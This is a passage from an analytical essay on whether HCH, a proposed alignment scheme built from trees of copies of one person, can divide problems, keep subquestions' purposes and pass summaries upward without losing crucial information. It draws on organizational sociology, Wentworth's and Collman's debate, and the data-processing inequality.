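For most other problems, a node in HCH needs stable parts, and his short working life makes them more important. Simon tells of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of a thousand parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten units into a larger one, so he loses only about five parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part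 added, Tempus completes about 44 of every million watches he starts, and by Simon's estimate he takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make one. A node is certain to be interrupted once, when his time runs out, and anything he hasn't turned into a usable answer by then is lost.

Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, yet common in nature, because complex systems form much faster when they can form from stable parts. This helps with questions about how the world works, but it may be less relevant to a new theory or a plan for a city, which hasn't had time to settle into stable parts. Simon also raised the possibility that complex systems without this structure exist and mostly escape our notice because they are too much for us to remember or calculate. Hugh might keep dividing such a problem as if it were an ordinary one.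 A tree of questions, like an outline, has no place for a link between details in different branches.

### Scarce interfaces

Wentworth argues that bureaucracies fail because people rarely find a good way to divide a problem unless somebody has already found it. The idea comes from Wentworth's essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, which uses "interface" for anything that translates between two structures that don't match.

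One of its examples is a refrigerator that belonged to Don Norman, who writes about design. It had two controls, marked "freezer" and "refrigerator", but only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so adjusting either control changed both temperatures. If two copies of Hugh each took one control, they would keep undoing each other's work, even if both wanted to keep the food fresh.

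Wentworth also once overheard a web designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about putting one item at the top of a page. The designer wanted everything else to stay where it was, while the engineer insisted that everything else had to move down. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, and the engineer's built them from the top down. Two fresh copies of Hugh would probably avoid this, since they would start with the same picture of a page. But if one copy has spent the day reading crash records and another has spent it reading construction contracts, they may begin to misunderstand each other in much the same way.

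The evidence that interfaces are scarce is mainly economic. Contract lawyers, tax accountants and programmers earn a good living by translating what people want into terms that a complicated system can use. Drivers can buy ten gallons of gasoline without an expert because the fuel and the gallon are both standard. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth adds that managers, entrepreneurs and real estate developers tend to earn more when they have more people to coordinate. Someone with a reliable method for dividing unfamiliar problems could make a lot of money from it.

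But high pay is fairly weak evidence for this. A reader of the coordination essay suggested that such work may pay well because it is unpleasant and risky, or because it requires trust, credentials and contacts that few people have. Copies of Hugh would find it easier to trust one another and would not need credentials.

Wentworth doesn't expect shared values to help much, because most people in the bureaucracies Wentworth has seen were already trying to help. At a car dealership, the marketing staff may advertise particular cars without the salespeople knowing which ones, so everyone is confused when a customer calls about one. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because the two groups sit apart and the salespeople would need the information in a different form. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer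 who needed to reach his marine counterpart had to walk to a pay phone. Wentworth considers government intelligence services a close match for HCH, since they exist to inform a decision-maker at the top, but has not found them less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

These cases show that people who want to cooperate can still lack a good interface. But a shared list would fix the dealership's problem, matching radios would have fixed the one in Grenada, and Hugh could give all his copies the same list or radio at once. Wentworth's claim is more troubling where the right division is unknown, or where any division loses something. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, one person knows what the business wants and the other knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to end up with a better contract, and says that centuries of practice haven't produced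 a good general solution. HCH divides knowledge in a similar way whenever Hugh hands a technical question to a copy who doesn't know why he is asking.

### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had served on many engineering teams and agreed that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them could alone. In Byrnes's experience, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands a large part of the whole task. They have to because "all abstractions are leaky".

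An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something without knowing how it works inside. It leaks when the inner workings turn out to matter anyway. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the term "leaky abstraction" in software, according to *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* (Ediger, 2022). Ediger also holds that some abstractions don't leak, and that people can trust these completely for their intended use. Ought's multiplication example is one, because a parent can use each product without knowing how his child worked it out.

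Hardware design is different. At one job, Byrnes often ended up sketching the algorithms, checking the specifications of lasers and chips, calculating whether enough signal would get through, and pinning down what the users needed. Byrnes wasn't the best person for each of these tasks, or even very good at them. But the best solution to a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip sometimes disappeared once somebody saw that the users needed something slightly different. To notice this, one person had to know a great deal about all the parts. The device divided neatly into physical parts, as Simon's silent safe does, but the decisions about those parts depended strongly on one another.

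For this reason, Byrnes argued, the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time. Each of the hundred would have eleven times as many colleagues to keep up with and a tenth of the time to do it, which leaves less than one percent as much time for each colleague.

Hugh's copies have an advantage over Byrnes's hundred people because each copy begins with everything Hugh knows. If Hugh is an experienced laser engineer, his copies already share much of the understanding that a team would have to build. But they don't share what they learn about this particular device, and on a new problem that may be most of what they need to know.

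A later online discussion of AI agents produced a useful test for such tasks. Suppose Alice is partway through a long job and her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable newcomer. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the job suits a chain of people who each work only briefly. Another participant added that a job may pass this test in principle and still go wrong, because the workers don't know which details they can safely leave out of the notes.

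### Where division works

Plenty of work does divide well. Wentworth gave the examples of production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods, where a factory can buy steel without knowing anything about mining. Wentworth was much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. A lemma has an exact statement, so a copy can prove it without knowing what it is for, and his parent can use it without reading the proof.

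The disagreement is about whether every important problem divides. To use HCH for aligning AI, people would have to divide that problem, then its parts, and so on. Wentworth argued that a single part that people can't divide would spoil the result. This is a little too strict, because a node can answer a small question without dividing it. A part causes trouble only if it is too big for one copy's working life, can't be divided well, and has no answer that Hugh could find by checking many candidates. Byrnes's laser device might well be such a part.

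In the 2022 discussion, another participant objected that groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, often by dividing the work. Nearly every company from the startup program Y Combinator that had sold or gone public for over $100 million had more than a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had about thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. A hundred people should also beat one person just by working a hundred times as many hours. Company sizes don't show whether they can still do so when nobody does a large share of the thinking, which is what matters for HCH.

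Another commenter offered a rough rule based on a handful of projects, mostly in programming, with between one and a hundred people. A team's output seemed to grow with the square root of its size, so a hundred people achieved about ten times as much as one. If the rule held for a tree of 1.1 billion copies with a day each, which is far beyond that evidence, the tree would achieve as much as one person working for about 33,000 days, or ninety years. So a tree could waste nearly all its labor and still far outdo Hugh's single day. But the Hugh at the top can't draw on everything the tree has learned, as a person could after working on a problem for ninety years.

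### Procedures worked out once

Shah points out that designers need to work out a procedure only once for all the copies. This is perhaps the best reason to expect HCH to divide problems better than an office does, because the procedure could be far too elaborate for any company to teach its staff. A parent might have to draw up a table of strong and weak links before he divides a question, ask several copies to propose different cuts, and have others look for links that each cut would break.

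Wentworth accepted this argument, but replied that if HCH depends on such procedures, they should be central to the proposals, and people should be testing them on humans now. Ought's experiments were the only work Wentworth knew of that roughly did this. Shah's coalition of Shahs would also need time to get used to a procedure and improve it. The copies in weak HCH don't have that time, so the procedure has to be improved before the tree runs or between rounds of training.

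A procedure can include instructions for finding a good cut and a list of cuts that worked before. When a problem is unfamiliar, Hugh still has to judge which parts are strongly linked, and he may not know until somebody has done much of the work. Adding copies won't necessarily make this easier. Wentworth observed that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and wanted a specific reason to expect that trend to reverse in a far larger tree.

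### Who supplies the safeguards

Joe Collman, also an alignment researcher, had pressed Wentworth on these points in 2021. Collman agreed with most of what Wentworth said about boundaries, but thought it mainly showed that HCH would be inefficient, and HCH was never meant to be efficient. He argued that the tree could spend over 99 percent of its time making its answers robust. It might work rather like science, with many teams trying different approaches, criticizing one another and failing more often than they succeed. Collman expected a cautious Hugh who still couldn't answer to admit it and perhaps suggest what to try next, and saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer instead.

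Wentworth answered that HCH will take such precautions only if the person at the top asks for them and knows how to make them useful. Few managers can get reliable work out of a giant bureaucracy even on simple tasks. If the reply to every objection is that Hugh can do something about it, HCH depends on a long, unwritten list of things Hugh must do. Wentworth wanted to see the whole list in advance.

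If Hugh asked HCH to write the list, his copies would have to know what belongs on it or ask copies of their own, and Wentworth didn't see where in the tree the missing items would come from. Watching the tree at work wouldn't reveal them either, because if everybody overlooks a question, the answer looks the same as if there had been nothing to overlook. Wentworth concluded that if a team can't work out the necessary safeguards beforehand, it shouldn't expect to work them out with HCH.

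Collman replied that of course there is an unwritten list, which is why the scheme includes a human. If designers could specify everything in advance, they probably wouldn't need a human. "Hugh" could also be a hand-picked team with good tools, and Collman was fairly confident that the right team would find the safeguards if it had a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH. The team could forward the original question, unaltered, to a scientific community inside strong HCH, so it wouldn't have to rely on a single way of dividing the problem. Members of that community could follow pointers back to the question and ask about anything ambiguous. Wentworth answered that even the original wording is only a stand-in for what the asker wants.

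Wentworth's claim that HCH can't help with questions nobody thought to ask seems too strong. People often recognize a good question they would never have thought of. If Hugh asked a thousand copies what could be wrong with the plan to rebuild ten junctions, one might ask whether anyone had died there, and Hugh would see at once that the question mattered. A reader made a related objection to Wentworth's later essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, arguing that people regularly hand over intellectual work successfully because checking work is often easier than doing it. So HCH could make Hugh's list longer, but it couldn't tell him when the list was complete, and copies with the same blind spot would all leave out the same item.

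Collman's defense of what HCH could achieve is convincing for problems like the silent safe, where waste does no harm because Hugh will recognize success. It is much weaker for Byrnes's device, if designing it requires understanding more than a person can learn in a day. As for safety, a cautious Hugh can admit only the failures he notices, and the copy who recommended rebuilding ten junctions had no reason to suspect one. The designer and the engineer knew they were failing to communicate, but Wentworth warns that people can also misunderstand each other without either realizing it.

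Offices are also protected by people who will ignore an arbitrary division of the work and do what is useful. A commenter in a discussion of Wentworth's views remarked that a functioning bureaucracy needs such people. A copy in weak HCH who sees only "Which junctions have the most crashes?" can't act this way because he doesn't know what would be useful. In strong HCH he could follow a pointer and find out, if he thought to look.

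Collman was less hopeful about systems that people could train in practice. Iterated amplification can't support such elaborate structures, and the necessary checking might make it uncompetitive, although Collman noted that the checking would only multiply the human training time by some constant. Even in the ideal tree, sending the council's question unaltered to a thousand teams only postpones dividing it. Unless someone on one of those teams can solve the whole problem in a day, someone will have to choose a part and describe it to a copy who knows nothing else about the case.

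## The question passed down: how a subquestion loses its purpose

When Hugh gives part of a problem to a copy, he usually describes it in a single question. He often doesn't say why he is asking, though the reason may determine which answers are useful. Sociologists have long studied a similar loss of purpose in offices. In what they call goal displacement, people pursue a means, or one small part of a goal, as if it were an end in itself.

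### Rules that become ends

TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarizes Herbert Simon's theory of administration, in which an organization's goals form a chain. Each goal is an end for the goals below it and a means to the goals above it. Hugh wants a ranking of junctions in order to choose street changes, and he wants street changes in order to save lives. Giving different goals to different people simplifies everyone's decisions. But people can judge an activity only against the goals above it, and the copy who ranks the junctions can't see any of those goals.

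The best-known account of how such a chain breaks is a 1940 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large office needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. They become so devoted to the rules that they stop thinking of the rules as serving a purpose. When a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, the officials can't adapt. The strictness that usually makes the office efficient makes it inefficient in that case, and the officials seldom fully realize this.

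Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. To become an American citizen, Balchen needed five years of continuous residence in the United States. The authorities ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had been on a ship flying the American flag and in a region that Americans had explored and claimed. The naturalization bureau explained that it had no authority to treat the region as American soil. That was a defensible reading of the rule, but it's hard to believe the rule was meant to keep out people who had gone on an American expedition.

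Whole organizations can drift in a similar way. Blau, Perrow and colleagues, in *Organizations*, find the idea already implicit in Robert Michels's 1911 study of German socialist parties and unions. Their leaders needed a strong organization to carry out a radical program, but eventually gave up the program to protect the organization from powerful opponents. In Philip Selznick's 1949 study, a government agency in a hostile district brought some of its local opponents into its leadership, which fundamentally changed its official policies. Selznick also thought that delegation causes drift inside an organization, because each department starts to put its own goals first.

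James March and Simon explained this partly by attention. People can't attend to everything, and the groups they belong to influence what they notice. Simon later described identification with groups as "the major selective mechanism controlling human attention in organizations" (quoted in Koumakhov 2016, *Simon on Social Identification*). People in a sales department might come to see all the firm's troubles as sales troubles, even if nobody pays them to think so.

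The evidence for this is mixed. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn found that executives tended to see a company's problems from their own department's point of view, but a later study by another researcher reached a different conclusion. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated both studies (*The selective perception of managers revisited*, 1997) and attributed the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more.

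Identification matters for Dai's argument that most organizational waste would disappear from economists' models if everyone shared the same values. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) complained that economists who explain organizations only by factors like opportunism and unequal information ignore authority, identification and coordination. If he was right, shared values could remove most of the waste in the models and still leave a good deal of trouble in real organizations.

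### Two ways to lose a purpose

People who write about AI alignment usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Lost Purposes* (2007) on this problem. Yudkowsky describes a shopper who opens a car door in order to drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. If the supermarket has no chocolate, the shopper doesn't keep opening and closing the door. In a large organization, though, somebody may earn a fee for every door opened, because door openings are easy to measure, and may not care whether anyone gets chocolate. Yudkowsky's real examples include a Soviet shoe factory that exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and American schools where most teachers spent less than an hour a week on science because they were preparing children for compulsory tests.

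Yudkowsky writes that with every link between an action and its consequence, "information is lost, incentive is lost". The essay mostly treats these together, but they are separate problems. A worker may gain from the task whether or not it helps anyone, or may not know what the task is for:

| | Knows what the task is for | Doesn't know what the task is for |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from the task even if it is useless | A factory manager who makes tiny shoes to meet a quota | A door opener who earns a fee and has never heard about the chocolate |
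| Gains nothing from a useless task | A shopper on the way to buy chocolate | A copy of Hugh counting crashes |

If every worker is Hugh and nobody pays him, he has little reason to do a task he knows is useless. But weak HCH is designed to withhold context, so most copies don't know what their task is for.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows that a purpose can be lost through ignorance alone. People who learned swordfighting from a teacher, instead of working it out themselves, may not understand why they should parry at one moment and spring at another. They may then miss the exceptions to what they were taught, even though they badly want to win.

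Yudkowsky also remarks that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves. The shopper, for example, remembers the chocolate while opening the car door. Although Hugh devised every plan in the tree, the copy who counts crashes has only Hugh's character, not his memory of making the plan, so he is more like the swordfighter with a teacher than the shopper.

The officials Merton describes may know what a rule is for and still become attached to it. Merton thought it "much too facile" to explain bureaucrats' resistance to change by their interests alone, and suggested that pride in their craft might matter more. A copy who exists for an hour has little time to grow proud of a procedure, but he can already be attached to one when he starts. Merton borrows the phrase "trained incapacity" from the economist Thorstein Veblen for skills that become blind spots when conditions change.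 If Hugh has spent twenty years as an engineer trying to reduce the number of collisions, all his copies will be inclined to count collisions, including any who check the work.

### How the traffic question goes wrong

The person at the root of the tree wants fewer deaths, but he asks which street changes would make the roads "safest", which to him means the same thing. Yet preventing collisions and preventing serious injuries when collisions happen are different goals with different remedies. *The Engineering Bucket* (2017), a blog post on road design, credits the Swedes with adding the goal of preventing serious injuries, which mostly calls for slower traffic. Engineers were already fairly good at preventing collisions, and have an extensive literature on how much each kind of street change reduces crashes. A copy who looks up road safety may well start with that literature.

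The copy who receives the question about street changes then narrows it to junctions and crashes. Suppose the city's records, if anyone put them side by side, would show this:

| | Crashes a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten junctions with the most crashes | 300 | 0.3 |
| Fast suburban roads | 20 | 3 |

These numbers are invented, but road deaths often happen away from the busiest streets. In one year, 70 percent of New Zealand's road deaths were on rural roads, according to the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff.

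The copy on the bottom level ranks the junctions correctly. His parent works out that the $20 million plan would prevent a third of the 300 crashes a year, or 100. If deaths at those junctions also fall by a third, the plan saves one life every ten years. The same reduction on the suburban roads would save one life a year. The parent doesn't see this because he asked about crashes and received answers only about crashes. Those answers contain no mistakes, so checking them would only make him more confident in the plan.

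Counting crashes makes the busiest junctions look too important, but it could make roundabouts look less useful than they are. He also asked how much rebuilding a junction reduces crashes. Cars that collide at a roundabout hit each other more slowly and at a different angle, as the article in The Spinoff explains, so a roundabout may prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes.

If Hugh told his copies to answer what he meant instead of what he wrote, a child might silently rank the junctions by deaths while the parent took the list for a ranking by crashes. The calculation would then go wrong in a new way, because the parent has to know what a figure counts before he can multiply it by another. Merton's offices similarly demand strict obedience because everybody depends on other people's work being predictable. It would be safer for the child to answer the question as written and then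 add a sentence about anything else that seems important, such as where people are dying.

A bad question does the most harm near the top. The root asked about street changes, so nobody answering that question is likely to suggest catching drunk drivers or sending ambulances faster. In the tree of 1.1 billion copies, with ten subquestions per node, a badly worded question from the root misdirects about 111 million copies (one child and everyone below him), while one sent to the bottom level misdirects a single copy. Putting the root's question to more copies wouldn't help much, since they would all start from the same words.

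### English as a proxy

The traffic question went wrong because Hugh and his copies narrowed it. Passing it on in full wouldn't completely solve the problem. As Wentworth told Collman, even the original English is only a proxy for what the asker wants to know.

In Wentworth's kind of theoretical research, one of the central skills is solving the problem behind a phrase rather than the phrase as written. A researcher may decide that a project needs a precise definition of "knowledge" and produce one that fits the word, but doesn't match the idea they had in mind or help with the problem that made a definition seem necessary. In an office, even when a boss explains an entire problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it, the staff may solve a different one. Wentworth says this happens all the time in software engineering.

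The council's question, how to cut traffic deaths, has the same weakness. The cheapest way might be to rebuild a highway ramp on the far side of the city. That would be a good answer to the question as written, but it would break the council's promise to the parents of the child who died on a suburban road. The Hugh at the root knows about the promise, but a copy who receives only the council's question doesn't.

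Copies of Hugh have an advantage over office staff because they can ask themselves when they would write such a sentence and what they would mean by it. If Hugh tends to write "safe" when he means that nobody gets killed, his copies know that. Wentworth notes that no boss can give instructions that cover every situation, so the people lower down constantly have to make judgment calls. Another Hugh is probably the best person to make those calls for Hugh.

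But the copy knows only what Hugh knew before the council's question arrived. He can guess an ordinary purpose that Hugh might have had, such as keeping people alive, but not one that depends on what other copies have discovered since. Ten levels down, a question may exist only because of a theory that some copy higher up invented an hour earlier, and the copy who receives the question can't work out that theory from knowing Hugh well. Being a copy therefore probably helps less at deeper levels.

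Wentworth's example from research also involves only one person. If people can lose track of what they meant after writing it down, a copy who has only the writing should be even more likely to miss the meaning.

Hugh can at least test his wording before he sends a question, in a way that few offices could. He can show the question to three fresh copies and ask what they think it is for. One might guess that an insurance company wants to know about junctions, and another that the city is planning bus routes. Hugh would then see how the question reads to someone without the background, which is hard for him to judge because he can't forget what he knows. The test takes some of his time and may miss a misunderstanding that would show up only once a copy started work.

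### Sending the reasons along

Often the parent could just give his reason. If he had written "Which junctions have the most crashes? I'm asking because the council wants to cut traffic deaths", he would probably have prevented the mistake with about ten extra words.

Reading time grows if every copy gets the full chain of questions above his own. At 20 words per question and 250 words per minute, a copy on the tenth level can read the nine questions above him in less than a minute. In a tree of a hundred levels, the copy at the bottom has 99 questions to read, which takes about eight of the perhaps fifteen minutes he has to work. The questions alone may not be enough. If each parent adds 300 words of explanation, the copy on the tenth level needs about eleven minutes to read the explanations. That would matter little to a copy with a whole day. Ought describes a similar limit on notes that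 one copy leaves for the next, which help only if the copies can write and read them in the time available.

Sending only the council's question and the parent's question would give the child much less to read, and would work in the traffic example. In a deep tree, though, the child might understand both questions without seeing how they are related.

A pointer to the parent's question takes almost no time until somebody opens it, but a child will open it only if he suspects he needs it. The copy who counts crashes has a clear question and good records, so he may see no reason to look. Hugh could require every copy to open the pointer, but then the copies would spend as long reading as if he had sent them the chain.

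A child who is unsure can also ask his parent for clarification. Even weak HCH allows a version of this, because the child can return a question as his answer, and the parent can then put an improved question to a new copy. The parent loses no time waiting, but he needs time to read and reply. If ten children each ask for one clarification, and each request takes three minutes, the parent needs half an hour, which a fifteen-minute copy doesn't have. Sometimes he won't know the answer and will have to ask his own parent. A child might also refuse a question that seems pointless, but if Hugh is too quick to refuse, no work will get done.

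Asking back also has a more basic weakness: people do it only when a question seems unclear. A careful copy would ask what "bad" means in "Which junctions are bad?", but "Which junctions have the most crashes?" is clear, so he would just count the crashes. In the replication by Beyer and colleagues, managers noticed more when the researchers encouraged them to name more problems. This suggests that Hugh could improve things a little by requiring every answer to end with several things the parent may have overlooked, though the parent would then have to read many useless remarks.

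Forwarding the original question undivided to many teams, as Collman proposed, would at least keep the council's words in front of everyone. In an office, giving several people the same instruction also helps to reveal ambiguity, because someone notices when two people interpret it differently. But a thousand copies of Hugh may all interpret the council's question the same way. Their similarity helps them understand each other, but it may not help them understand the council, which isn't a copy of Hugh. If they all misread the question in the same way, none of them will disagree.

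### Why not tell everyone everything

Small, self-contained questions also have advantages. Anyone with the crash records can check a ranking of junctions without knowing who wanted it. If the right answer depends on the purpose, a checker has to read what the copy read and decide whether the copy understood it. An insurance company and a city council might send the same question and need different lists. A model trained on the tree's answers would then have to learn from each question and its history, because the question alone would no longer determine the answer.

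More context can also make people worse at their jobs. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated organizations whose members had to pursive several weakly related goals at once. The simulated workers couldn't trade one goal off against another, so when they had many goals, they rarely found a change that was good for all of them and mostly stuck with what they were already doing. This "performance freeze" got worse when the workers' tasks depended on one another.

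Three simplifications helped. Everyone could pursue a single goal, each department could pursue a different goal, or everyone could pursue one goal at a time and switch between them. Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that managers should deliberately give people an incomplete view of the organization's goals. They point out that the difficulty remains even when everybody has the same preferences and information, so using copies of one person wouldn't remove it.

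Hugh is less rigid than the simulated workers, because he can accept a few more dented bumpers to save a life. The simulation also fits firms that track fifty or sixty headline measures better than it fits a copy who needed to hear only that the council cared about deaths. But it is still a good argument against sending a copy everything. A copy who knows about the deaths, the budget, the promise to the parents and everything the council would refuse may spend his hour weighing these against one another. He may even start on the whole problem himself instead of counting the crashes.

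Ideally a parent would send only the facts that would change the child's answer, but to choose them he needs some idea of what the child will find. The copy who asked about crashes would have had to suspect that crashes and deaths happen in different places, and neither he nor the root knew that yet.

In this case the root could have found out in time by asking his questions one after another. If he had first read the answer about who dies and where, he could have asked which changes to the suburban roads would prevent the most deaths. An office that waited for each report before commissioning the next might lose weeks. In the ideal tree Hugh loses nothing by waiting, although people training a real system would have to wait for each answer. But Hugh still has to choose to ask about the deaths before the streets, without yet knowing why the order matters.

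## The answer passed up: what summaries leave out

Even if the root asks his questions in the right order, he has to decide from answers that are far shorter than the work behind them. The economist Anthony Downs faced the same problem as an author when he wrote *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He had written a book of about 180,000 words on how government bureaus make decisions, and the American Economic Association allowed him 3,300 words to present it. He used about 1,800 of them to explain his assumptions, which left 1,500, less than one percent of the book's length, for a list of conclusions "denuded of all explanatory material". Nobody knew the book better or had more reason to want readers to understand it, but he still had to leave out the explanations.

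### How much a parent can read

Suppose every copy of Hugh works for fifteen minutes, asks ten subquestions, and spends five minutes reading the answers. At 250 words a minute he can read 1,250 words, or about two and a half pages, so each answer can be 125 words long. With seven levels, the tree has about 1.1 million copies. A million of them are on the bottom level, where each reads five pages of the city's records in ten minutes.

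Together the bottom copies read five million pages. Each reduces his five pages to 125 words, and then each copy in the five levels between them and the root condenses ten answers into one of the same length. The root reads two and a half pages, or one word for every two million that the bottom copies read. Giving the copies more time wouldn't change this ratio, because a copy with a whole day could read far more, but so could the copies below him.

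Changing the shape of the tree doesn't help much either. Downs pointed out, in a passage cited by Nautilus' *Gatekeepers, Intermediaries, and the Attention Deficit*, that the longer messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. If Hugh asks fifty copies instead of ten, he can read only 25 words from each. If he asks two, he can read 625 words from each, but the tree needs 21 levels to have a million copies at the bottom, and a fact from the records has to survive many more summaries.

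Most of the five million pages are probably irrelevant to traffic deaths, and a good summary should leave them out. But the copies deciding what to leave out know only their own part of the problem.

### Self-interest and shortage of time

According to Downs, officials "inevitably distort information which they relay upwards to their superiors". He thought that under many common conditions officials at each level add to the distortion instead of correcting it. The people at the top may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believe and want. He didn't estimate how much distortion each level adds.

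Downs assumed that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time. Those he called climbers want power, income and prestige, while others mainly want to keep what they have. Gordon Tullock, who wrote *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) after nine years in the US State Department, similarly thought that officials get ahead by pleasing their superiors. Copies of Hugh have no careers, so they have much less reason to send up flattering reports. Downs expected a bureau to be easier and cheaper to run when its members share goals, and thought this was why bureaus recruit selectively. HCH is the extreme case of selective recruitment, because every member is a copy of the same person.

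Tullock also described a kind of loss that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He compared a hierarchy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game also known as telephone. In an Econlib article on his work, Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quote his view that errors increase exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

Another Econlib article calls the loss of information on the way up "information leakage" and gives several causes that don't involve dishonesty. Experts have to choose what to include because time is short. They lose precision when they translate jargon into ordinary language, and other people may take their metaphors literally. The article's author once described a blizzard to students in Louisiana as a "hurricane with snow", which conveyed how serious it was but could mislead someone who heard it third-hand. Hugh's copies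 would know his jargon and probably recognize his metaphors, but they would still be short of time and have to choose what to include.

Shortage of time may even be worse for HCH than for an office. Coyne reports in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* that Tullock thought senior officials would need talent "hundreds of times as great" to process everything their subordinates know. An office can at least try to promote its ablest people, but in HCH the Hugh at the root is exactly as able as the Hugh who counts crashes.

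In real cases, the two kinds of loss can rarely be separated. Coyne applies Tullock's ideas to the American occupation of Iraq. In 2003 its head, L. Paul Bremer, dismissed thousands of Baath party members from government and military posts, and the country lost people who knew how its institutions worked. Coyne attributes this partly to how hard it is to get local knowledge to the top of a large bureaucracy, but he also describes bitter rivalry among the American agencies involved, so we can't tell from this case how much a bureaucracy of sincere colleagues would have missed.

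Tullock recommended letting people lower down make more of the decisions and checking their work at random. Downs recommended redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, though these look wasteful. HCH can tolerate the waste. Hugh could have three copies summarize the same ten answers, but they would probably all leave out the same things. Random checks might work better. If the root read the full notes of a few bottom-level copies, he might discover that they had all ignored pedestrians. But he would be very unlikely to find a single important page among five million this way.

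### Conclusions without their doubts

A summary can also make its reader too confident. March and Simon's *Organizations* introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on only the conclusions. The recipients can't judge how strong the evidence was, so they tend to treat the conclusions as facts.

Suppose the copy working out how much rebuilding a junction reduces crashes had found three studies, with estimates of 10, 30 and 60 percent. He reports "about a third". His parent uses this to tell the root that the plan would prevent 100 crashes a year. Based on the studies, the number could be anywhere from 30 to 180. After two steps, the root has a single number and no reason to doubt it, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated.

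Hugh could require a range with every estimate. This would help, but to combine ten ranges, a parent needs to know where they came from. If five branches relied on the same weak study, any error in that study will affect all five estimates, and the ranges alone don't show that they share a source. Adding the sources would use more of the 125 words.

Downs expected bureaus to choose policies that take too little account of uncertainty. He blamed the biases of the officials who draw up the options, and he thought time pressure, which a copy with fifteen minutes always faces, would make the problem worse.

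### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any chain of summaries can achieve. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how uncertain someone is about *X*, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces that uncertainty on average:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Let *X* be the city's records, *M*<sub>1</sub> the answer written by a copy who read them, *M*<sub>2</sub> the answer his parent wrote after reading *M*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If each copy uses only the message he received, then

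*I*(*X*; *M*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ *I*(*X*; *M*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ ... ≥ *I*(*X*; *M<sub>n</sub>*)

By the data-processing inequality, information about the original facts can't increase along a chain of messages. The parent can't recover a pedestrian's death from a ranking that doesn't depend on it, however clever he is.

Shortening an answer can be harmless. The inequality also holds if we replace *X* with whatever the root needs to know. If the root needs only the number of deaths last year, that one number preserves everything relevant in thousands of records.

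HCH is also a tree, so a parent can know more than any one of his children, but the inequality limits him to what all their answers contain together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its model, a chain that only relays one signal over unreliable links weakens it by a constant factor at each step, and a chain with such links is useful only if the intermediate steps add new evidence. Parents in HCH do this by combining answers from different branches.

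The tree loses information in transmission, but one person couldn't have taken it all in. *PACE* (2026) describes an argument by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela that uses this kind of inequality to favor a single thinker over a team. With a fixed total amount of thinking, one language model should have at least as much information about the solution as several models that pass their reasoning to each other. This assumes that the single model can use a long text as well as a short one. Hugh doesn't meet that condition, because he would need about nineteen years without sleep to read the five million pages, and he would forget most of them.

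### A fact in two halves

A tree can lose a decisive fact even when every copy makes a sensible choice about what to report. Suppose rebuilding the worst junction will close it for a year, with a detour along either Mill Road or Station Road. A new primary school is about to open on one of those roads. If the detour passes the school, it will send heavy traffic past small children every morning.

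One copy, deep in the branch on street changes, learns the route of the detour. Another, deep in the branch on who dies and where, learns the address of the school. Neither knows what the other has found, and to each of them the two possibilities for the other's fact are equally likely:

| Detour | School | Does the detour pass the school? | First copy's estimate | Second copy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
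| Mill Road | Mill Road | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Mill Road | Station Road | No | 50% | 50% |
| Station Road | Mill Road | No | 50% | 50% |
| Station Road | Station Road | Yes | 50% | 50% |

The first copy has 125 words and a lot to report. The name of the road doesn't change his estimate of the danger, so he leaves it out. The second copy leaves out the school's address for the same reason. Each fact alone provides zero bits of information about the danger, but together they provide one bit, which settles the question. A rule like "report only what changes the answer" makes both copies leave out their facts.

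The root can't tell that anything is missing, because these two answers, unlike the reports on junctions and suburban deaths, don't conflict. It wouldn't help if both copies reported their estimates of the danger, since both estimates would be 50 percent whatever the roads were like.

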